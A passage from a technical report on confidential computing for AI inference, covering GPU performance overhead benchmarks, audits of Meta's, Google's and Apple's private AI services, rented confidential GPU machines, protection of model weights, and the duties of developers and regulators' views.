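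The processor also has to read back the new tokens, which serving software normally copies in the background while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the scheduler, so the GPU sits idle. Moving the copy to a separate thread fixes this.

When a model runs on several GPUs, traffic between them adds a third source of overhead. In the Confidential.ai tests, encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 18%, so transfers took roughly 12% to 22% longer.

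### A formula for the overhead

These costs give a rough formula for how much longer each step takes:

overhead = (N × 12 µs + k × L) / T

N is the number of commands per step, and T is the length of the step without confidential mode. L is the time in each step spent waiting for traffic between GPUs, and k is between 0.12 and 0.22. The first cost is fixed for each step, so a larger batch spreads it over more tokens. The second cost grows with the traffic.

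For a small batch, take the benchmark's test of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on one B200 with the serving program vLLM. With 8 requests at a time, the server produced 1,772 tokens a second without confidential mode, so each step took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds. vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, and L is zero because there is only one GPU:

- Added time: 185 × 12 µs = 2.22 ms
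- Overhead: 2.22 / 4.51 = 49%
- Throughput lost: 1 − 4.51 / 6.73 = 33%

The measured step in confidential mode took 6.79 milliseconds, close to the predicted 6.73.

A larger batch gives the GPU more arithmetic per step but needs about the same number of commands. If the step grows to 15 milliseconds, the same 2.22 milliseconds adds 15% to it and cuts the server's throughput by 13%. The benchmark's figure of about 15% overhead for a production-sized batch is a projection, not a measurement.

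The close match for the small batch is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper first attributes the whole delay to the 185 commands and later uses the same result as an example of the delay from reading back tokens. Both probably contribute to the delay.

The formula also fails for software that hasn't fixed the read-back problem. On SGLang, another serving program, the loss for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 34% with 16 simultaneous requests to 39% with 64. If the overhead were fixed, the loss should have shrunk.

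The 12-microsecond figure isn't constant either. With all eight GPUs in one confidential group, sending a command took about 31 microseconds in total. Confidential computing also adds a fixed delay to each exchange between GPUs, which Verma and Drean (2026) found to be about 10 to 15 microseconds in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* The delay was nearly the same on the older Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt that traffic, so encryption can't be the main cause. The formula is most useful for judging whether a larger batch or fewer commands would help a particular service.

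### Measured losses on GPUs

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. They tested Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on eight B300s. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives the company's own figures for the same type of GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested the older H100 on a rented Google Cloud server in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

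Each study compared confidential mode with an ordinary VM using the same type of GPU.

| Source | Hardware | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD host | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, TDX | Mistral 7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, TDX | Qwen3 30B | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | About 26% to 39% |
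| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, TDX | Kimi K2.6, unmodified vLLM | 30% to 48% |
| Confidential.ai benchmarks | One B200, TDX | Qwen3 8B, unmodified SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| Confidential.ai benchmarks | One B200, TDX | Qwen2.5 72B, patched SGLang | Under 1% for most loads |
| Confidential.ai benchmarks | Four or eight B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, TDX | Qwen3.5 397B, patched SGLang | 1.0% to 7.5% |

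Some of these figures differ from those in the papers. Wang and colleagues reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided by the slower, confidential result. Schambach and colleagues reported 35% to 63%, and their figures for the delay between tokens suggest they did the same.

Much of the spread in overhead comes from software. Verma and Drean measured an overhead of about 1% on a single B300 with a version of TensorRT-LLM that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode, while unmodified vLLM was far slower. Schambach and colleagues used a much older version of TensorRT-LLM, which may be why their overhead was so much higher.

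The performance loss also depends on the workload. Schambach and colleagues measured the smallest loss with the largest batch. Verma and Drean's worst result came from a single request with a short prompt, where the fixed overhead was spread over little GPU arithmetic. They also found that speculative decoding roughly tripled the overhead on one GPU, to about 70%.

Chrapek and colleagues' low figure is harder to explain, since they also used vLLM. Hopper GPUs add less delay to each command than Blackwell GPUs do. An older vLLM may also have run less work in parallel with the GPU, which would leave less for confidential mode to disrupt.

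All three sources on Blackwell have a commercial interest in confidential computing. They agree that tuned software loses little performance, and two of them also published the large losses from untuned software, which makes their results more credible. Their tests don't cover every cost, as none of the published configurations lists the side-channel defences described earlier, such as a token table that hides its lookups.

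The hospital's workload could be one of those that protection slows more, because summarising a record means reading a long prompt and writing a short answer, and the GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt. In the Confidential.ai tests, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% with answers of 256 tokens and about 1% with answers of 2,048. With prompts of 32,000 tokens and short answers, under different settings, it lost 14.5%.

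Dividing the work differently might reduce that loss. Qwen3.5 397B lost only 1.9% on prompts of that length when each GPU handled the attention calculations for its own requests instead of sharing them with other GPUs. The comparison isn't exact because the two tests used different models.

Protection slows training more than inference because GPUs exchange data constantly during training. The Confidential.ai team found that training steps took 11% to 13% longer on eight GPUs with recommended settings. Verma and Drean measured an 18% to 32% drop in training throughput, with the largest drops when they updated only a small set of added weights.

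### The wait for the first token

Users notice the wait before an answer starts more than they notice the server's total output. On one B200 running a 120-billion-parameter model, confidential mode increased the average wait from 718 to 778 milliseconds with 32 simultaneous requests. With unmodified SGLang and a smaller model, the average wait rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, or 58%. Schambach and colleagues measured increases of 11% to 38% for single requests, with the smallest increase for the longest prompts.

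Wang and colleagues reported increases of 22% and 28%, but those figures mostly reflect time spent waiting in a queue. They sent Mistral 7B ten requests a second, although their other test shows that the server could finish only about 1.5 a second. The average request therefore waited 280 seconds for its first token without confidential mode and 341 seconds with it. A service with that much traffic would need more GPUs in either mode.

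In tests that instead kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the difference was usually below 10% once the server was fully loaded. Qwen3 30B reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it. Between 32 and 40 requests, the confidential server can appear much slower because only its queue has started to grow.

### Loading and swapping models

Before the service can answer requests, the guest has to copy the model's weights to the GPU through encrypted bounce buffers. The Confidential.ai team measured a copying speed of 3.5 gigabytes a second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, copying a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, would take 40 seconds instead of about 3.

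Software can also reduce this delay. Programs usually speed up such copies by locking the data in place in main memory so that the GPU can fetch it directly. Verma and Drean found that this method ran at only about a fifth of its usual speed in confidential mode, and that copying from ordinary memory was faster, at 15 gigabytes a second. At that rate, the 140 gigabytes would take about 9 seconds.

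Attestation adds little delay. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds to check a TDX guest and its H200 together, with the verifier on the same server. A developer who starts the service once a day would hardly notice that.

Loading takes a lot of time when a service keeps switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on cut throughput by 31% to 41%. The confidential server answered 50% of requests within 40 seconds, compared with 70% for the ordinary server.

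A model too large for GPU memory loses more performance, because the server has to move weights back and forth as it runs. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports a loss of up to 88.2% in this case. Both studies used software from 2024 or early 2025, but the slow link remains, so developers still benefit from keeping the weights and the key-value cache in GPU memory.

Splitting a model across several servers is also difficult. Confidential mode blocks the feature that lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly, so the data must pass through the CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. The Blackwell studies tested only single servers.

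### Price per token

If the provider charges the same hourly rate for a GPU in either mode, the cost per token rises in proportion to the GPU time each token takes. A server that loses 3% of its throughput needs about 3% more GPU time per token, and one that loses 39%, as unmodified SGLang did in its worst case, needs 64% more. With a loss that large, the developer would save far more by fixing the software than by negotiating the hourly price.

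For a small model with little traffic, a TDX guest without a GPU may be cheaper than a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B in a TDX guest and on a confidential H100, using Google Cloud's discounted spot prices for the processors. The GPU cost up to 100% more with small batches, because much of its capacity went unused. The costs evened out at 128 requests per batch. With four requests per batch, doubling the prompt length made the GPU go from 86% more expensive to 10% cheaper.

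Those results apply to a model that fits easily on one processor. The comparison also predates the Blackwell benchmarks, and cloud prices change.

### No measurements on CCA chips

No published benchmark appears to measure CCA on a chip that implements it. Tom's Hardware describes the overhead on Microsoft's Cobalt 200 as low but gives no figures.

Researchers use two substitutes for a CCA processor. One is Arm's simulator, which runs the real CCA instructions but doesn't reproduce a processor's timing. *RealmEye* measured its software this way and notes that, because the simulator leaves out caches, its cycle counts show only relative overhead.

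The other substitute is an ordinary Arm board running modified CCA firmware. *OpenCCA* (2025) reports that booting a Realm with 1 gigabyte of memory on a Radxa Rock 5B took 1.19% more instructions and 1.15% more processor cycles. The board's hardware has no granule protection table, so these figures exclude the overhead of checking every memory access. They are also weak evidence of how a large model would perform on a server. *CAEC* (2025), which presents a design for sharing data between Realms, tests language models on a similar board and uses the simulator only to check compatibility.

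In a talk on the OpenCCA project, Bertschi (2026) listed Cobalt 200, NVIDIA's Vera and Fujitsu's Monaka, due in 2027, as the likely first server chips with CCA. Vera will matter most for the overhead of AI workloads. Its direct link to the GPUs might remove much of the delay in loading models, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the overhead of each GPU command.

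## AI services that run on confidential computing

Meta, Google and Apple already run AI features for phone users on confidential hardware, and several companies rent out confidential GPU machines. These services show that the technology can handle real traffic and that ordinary phones can check attestation before sending anything. They don't prove that no operator has ever read a prompt, because a host that attacked its own guests might leave no trace, as the DDRop attack on TDX showed. Better evidence comes from what outsiders can verify and what auditors found when an operator let them read the code.

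### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so a model on Meta's servers normally can't summarise them. Meta's Private Processing decrypts them only inside SEV-SNP guests and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, reviewed the service for the security firm NCC Group and traced one request:

1. The phone gets an anonymous token from Meta, which lets it use the service without identifying its owner.
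2. It encrypts the chosen messages in two layers and sends them to a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly sees the phone's address but not the messages.
3. Fastly forwards the request to a Meta gateway, which removes the outer layer. The gateway sees neither the messages nor the phone's address.
4. An orchestrator program in an SEV-SNP guest removes the inner layer. The phone checks this guest's attestation before it sends the messages.
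5. The orchestrator passes the text to a model that writes the summary. Another model checks that the summary meets Meta's standards. Each model runs in its own guest with its own GPU.

The relay addresses an attack that the hardware doesn't prevent, in which Meta tampers with one server and then tries to send a particular person's messages there. If Meta doesn't know whose request it is handling, it would have to compromise much of the service to reach that person.

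Two firms reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing service in the first half of 2025. Hess, Hussain and colleagues at Trail of Bits (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that they found 28 issues, eight of high severity, in 12 engineer-weeks. Meta resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. NCC Group spent 115 person-days and reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16.

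Several of the worst flaws let a dishonest host change what the guest did without changing its measurement. According to Trail of Bits, the guest loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken the measurement, so a Meta insider could have used it to make the guest run extra code. The host also supplied tables describing the machine's hardware, and could have listed fake devices in them to gain access to the guest's private memory. In both cases the phone would have received a valid report with the expected hash. The guests that ran the models also didn't verify their GPUs' attestation at first, so a host could have attached a GPU in ordinary mode. Meta fixed all three flaws, none of which came from AMD's or NVIDIA's chips.

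The auditors wanted phones to enforce stricter SEV-SNP settings. As a partial fix, Meta switched off simultaneous multithreading on its servers and had phones check that it was off. This should have blocked StackWarp, a later attack that works from the second thread of the guest's core.

Two of the issues that Meta left open look more serious now than they did in 2025. Hess and colleagues warned that tokenizing a message might leak its text through the processor's caches, and rated this as informational. Hornetz and colleagues have since recovered prompts from a TDX guest this way, though with different serving software and small models. The auditors also gave a low severity rating to the visible size of the model's answers, the kind of signal that the Whisper Leak attack uses to guess a conversation's topic.

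The audits cover physical attacks in less detail. Trail of Bits assumed that Meta insiders might have physical access but didn't try to tamper with the hardware. It found that WhatsApp would accept a report from any genuine AMD chip, including one an attacker had broken elsewhere. Meta now records each server's identity when the server joins the service, and publishes a digest of its chip's certificate in a log run by Cloudflare. This reveals later hardware changes, but not a chip that someone had compromised before the server joined.

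Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log includes device identifiers. That seems too optimistic, because an insider at Meta could tamper with a machine whose identifier is already in the log. Both reports date from August 2025, two months before the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from an SEV-SNP guest over the memory bus.

Hess and colleagues "did not find any indication that user data is available to Meta" during or after processing. This finding covers the code they saw. Outsiders can't fully repeat the check because they can't rebuild the guest images from public source code. NCC Group concludes that users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the closed parts, to guard its signing keys and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, both audits found that the service's security still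 depends on trust.

In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant that also runs on Private Processing, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). The 2025 audits looked at message summaries, so they don't cover Incognito Chat.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's service handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. The models run on Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), while SEV-SNP guests receive the requests, choose a TPU and filter the answers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system after a 100-person-day review, also by NCC Group.

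A WhatsApp client checks AMD's signature itself, but a phone that uses Google's service relies on Google to do so. The phone has a public key built in. Google's key storage service holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server that presents a token from Borg Prime, which manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

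Google could therefore read users' data if Borg Prime issued a false token to a modified server. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the design protects well against a rogue employee, because no single insider can compromise the central components, but not against Google as an organisation.

They consider this unavoidable. Whoever designs the chip that runs the model could add a hidden channel to it, and the mathematical alternatives are far too slow. These include homomorphic encryption and splitting each computation among several companies so that none of them sees the data. They estimate that inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle.

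The argument is sound for the TPU, but it isn't a reason for the phone to leave the attestation check to Google. If the phone compared the SEV-SNP report with a public log, it would still have to trust the TPU, but Google could no longer swap in a different receiving server by issuing one false token. Google publishes hashes of the service's software and says it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

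The main findings of NCC Group's review were minor. For example, timing in the relay that hides users' internet addresses might reveal who sent a request, though Google replies that traffic from many users makes this hard. The review's scope matters more than its findings, because Google excluded the SEV-SNP platform that isolates the servers. Google says administrators can't get into the workloads and that it has hardened the TPU machines against physical theft of data. NCC Group reviewed the TPU platform as part of the overall architecture, which is weaker evidence than a test of the hardware.

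### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests from Apple Intelligence, its AI features. It used servers with Apple's own chips, so it needed neither Intel nor AMD. The user's device sends a request only after checking a public log to confirm that the server runs software Apple has published. Apple also released a security guide, some of the source code and a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software on a Mac.

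Apple designs the chip, writes the software and runs the service, so no independent manufacturer vouches for the hardware. In return, outsiders get an unusually good view of the software, and at least one of them found a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the program that sets up a server could write files where it shouldn't, and that Apple paid a $150,000 reward for the discovery. In the research environment, the flaw exposed details such as token counts and timing, but no prompts, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026). An altered server also looked the same as a clean one in every attestation field the researcher could inspect. Meta had made a similar mistake with its settings file. Apple has fixed the flaw.

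In June 2026 Apple began to run part of the service in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the new servers use Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Titan, a security chip that Google designs. The servers with Apple chips remain in use alongside them, according to InfoQ (2026). Apple's design adds several protections to an ordinary confidential VM:

- *A list of machines.* Apple keeps a public, append-only record of every Google server in the service. A stolen Intel key from some other server would therefore not be enough to impersonate one.
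- *Two vendors.* For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent companies. An attacker who forged Intel's part would still need to forge the other.
- *Open host software.* Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of what users trust, and makes them open to inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Apple and Google wrote an open-source host stack for the purpose.
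- *A separate guest for keys.* The keys sit in a confidential VM that takes no input from outside.

Open host software addresses side-channel attacks, which TDX leaves to the guest to prevent. If the published hypervisor doesn't watch the guest's pages or caches, and attestation shows that this hypervisor is running, the attacks described earlier can't use it to observe the guest. A technician with an interposer could still attack a listed machine, and Apple's announcement doesn't describe a defence against that. The announcement also says that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

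Apple publishes a quarterly report in which an outside auditor examines how the company sets up and verifies its servers. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves.

| | Meta | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection on the processor | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP | Apple's own chips; TDX in Google's data centres |
| Where the model runs | NVIDIA GPUs | Google TPUs | Apple's own chips; NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres |
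| Who checks the server's report | User's phone | Borg Prime, run by Google | User's device |
| What outsiders can inspect | Hashes of guest images and chip certificates; images not fully reproducible | Hashes of the software | The software itself, some source code and a research environment |
| Outside reviews | Trail of Bits and NCC Group, 2025 | NCC Group, 2025, without the SEV-SNP platform | Quarterly audits of server set-up; rewards for researchers |

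### Renting a confidential GPU

Developers can rent confidential machines with GPUs instead of building their own infrastructure. The protection on the processor differs between products, even those from the same company.

| Machine | Processor | Protection | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | AMD EPYC, fourth generation | SEV-SNP | One H100 |
| Google Cloud A3 High | Intel Xeon, fourth generation | TDX | One H100 |
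| Google Cloud G4 | AMD EPYC, fifth generation | SEV | One RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) |

The Azure entries come from Microsoft and the Google entries from Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. Azure also made its TDX confidential VMs generally available in February 2026, according to Microsoft's blog post *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026). None of these products uses Arm CCA.

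The G4 uses plain SEV, which doesn't stop a malicious host from putting old data back into the guest. Google Cloud describes SEV as providing confidentiality and says SEV-SNP adds integrity and hardware-rooted attestation.

Attestation on the G4 is weaker too. Google Cloud attests SEV machines through a virtual TPM, which is software that Google supplies, while Intel's module provides the evidence on TDX machines. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) quotes a G4 customer who chose the machine for "hardware-signed attestation" of both the processor and the GPU. Google's documentation appears to support that only for the GPU. Without a trustworthy report on the guest, the GPU's report could describe a GPU in another server.

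Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists confidential G4 machines in 36 zones (groups of data centres) and A3 machines in three, so the weaker G4 is easier to rent. Google Cloud's SEV-SNP machines have no GPU and use EPYC 7003 processors, the generation whose attestation reports Shen and Qin learned to forge.

Each of the three GPU machines has only one GPU, and Google doesn't support joining its confidential GPU machines into a cluster. The H100 in Azure's machine has 94 gigabytes of memory, according to Microsoft, which is too little for a 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 140 gigabytes. To run a model that doesn't fit on one GPU, a developer needs an eight-GPU server like those that Confidential.ai and Tinfoil tested, or an agreement with a cloud provider like the one Apple made.

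### Protecting weights from the cloud provider

The phone services protect users' prompts from the companies that run those services. A developer that rents servers also has to protect its model weights from the server provider, and there is much less public evidence that anyone does this in production.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* introduces a white paper, written with Pattern Labs, on tools to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights and its users' data. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes the work as a step towards letting developers deploy powerful models with cryptographic guarantees. Neither company appears to have said that Anthropic serves its Claude models using confidential computing.

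Anthropic commits to certain levels of security in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a competent espionage team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google could use physical access to extract the weights from a machine that runs Anthropic's model. The essay is an opinion and doesn't report a theft, but TEE.fail and DDRop support its technical premise by showing that physical access can defeat TDX and, to varying degrees, SEV-SNP. Adopting confidential VMs would therefore make such a theft harder but not impossible.

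NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the same distinction for companies that run a developer's model on their own servers. Staff with privileged access to the host, the storage, the network or the data centre shouldn't be able to see the weights through normal controls. This would stop an administrator from stealing the weights by copying a disk or dumping the guest's memory, which are probably the easiest ways to do it. The guarantee doesn't cover side channels or physical attacks, so a provider could still get around it by sending a technician to the server.

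Apple's arrangement with Google is the largest public case of a company protecting its workload in another company's cloud, but it is limited evidence of how well confidential computing protects model weights from the cloud provider. Apple built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini family, so Google has less reason to steal them than an unrelated provider would. Apple's announcement also focuses on user data.

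### What the customer has to do

A developer who rents a confidential VM takes on much of the work that Meta's and Apple's engineers did, and can make the same mistakes. The table lists each of these tasks with a case where something went wrong or could have.

| Duty | Case |
|---|---|
| Measure everything the guest loads at boot, or treat it as hostile | Settings files at Meta and at Apple changed a server without changing its report |
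| Check the GPU before sending it weights or prompts | Meta's model servers skipped this check until auditors noticed |
| Compare the reported firmware version with the chip's certificate | WhatsApp trusted the version that the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could fake |
| Raise the minimum version after each security bulletin | Google Cloud announced flaws in TDX in February 2026 and in SEV-SNP in April; Google Cloud added another in TDX in August |
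| Keep the verifier working when the platform changes | In October 2025 a firmware update on Google Cloud changed the format of SEV-SNP reports, which could break older verifiers |
| Make failed checks stop the service | Hess and colleagues found that one of Meta's software checks could fail silently |
| Guard the people and systems that release keys | NVIDIA doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator |

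Developers may be tempted to weaken attestation checks when an update breaks them. In June 2025, remote attestation stopped working on Google Cloud guests that ran Ubuntu 25.04, and Google advised customers to go back to an older version. If this stopped a developer's service, the fastest way to restore it could have been to release the weights key without requiring an attestation report. The service would have looked normal to users, but the cloud provider could have obtained the key by running an unprotected guest.

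Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which the developer gives the system an old report, a wrong hash or a GPU in ordinary mode and confirms that it refuses each one. Tests of normal operation wouldn't reveal a missing check, because a service without the check would pass them too.

A customer can also buy a service in which someone else does this work, such as Model Vault Encrypted from Cohere, a language model developer. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that neither the infrastructure provider nor Cohere can read prompts and answers during inference. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that the service runs in a confidential VM such as TDX or SEV-SNP and uses Intel Trust Authority to check attestation. The hospital could use the service without running its own verifier, but it would still need someone independent to confirm that the approved software does what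 Cohere says.

### What regulators say

No regulator appears to have published an assessment of any of these services. The operators commissioned the audits and decided what to leave out, as Google did with its SEV-SNP platform. The Common Criteria profile needed for formal certification doesn't exist yet.

The designs of these services partly address the concern of France's ANSSI about targeted attacks by administrators. Meta's relay makes it hard to target one user, and Apple's list of machines and second vendor make it harder to forge an attestation report. ANSSI would probably still object that the operator controls the building.

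A spokesperson for Germany's BSI raises a different issue, that customers still depend on services such as identity and key management. This matters to governments and hospitals that want digital sovereignty, meaning control over their data and systems without depending on a foreign company. The issue applies to Azure's standard design. According to Microsoft, a confidential VM produces its evidence through a virtual TPM, Microsoft's own attestation service can check that evidence, and Azure's key store can rely on the result. A German hospital that accepted these defaults would depend on Microsoft at every step, even if the hardware worked perfectly.

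The hospital would reduce that dependence by keeping its keys and verifier outside Azure, but Microsoft could still suspend its account, and a foreign government could order Microsoft to do so.
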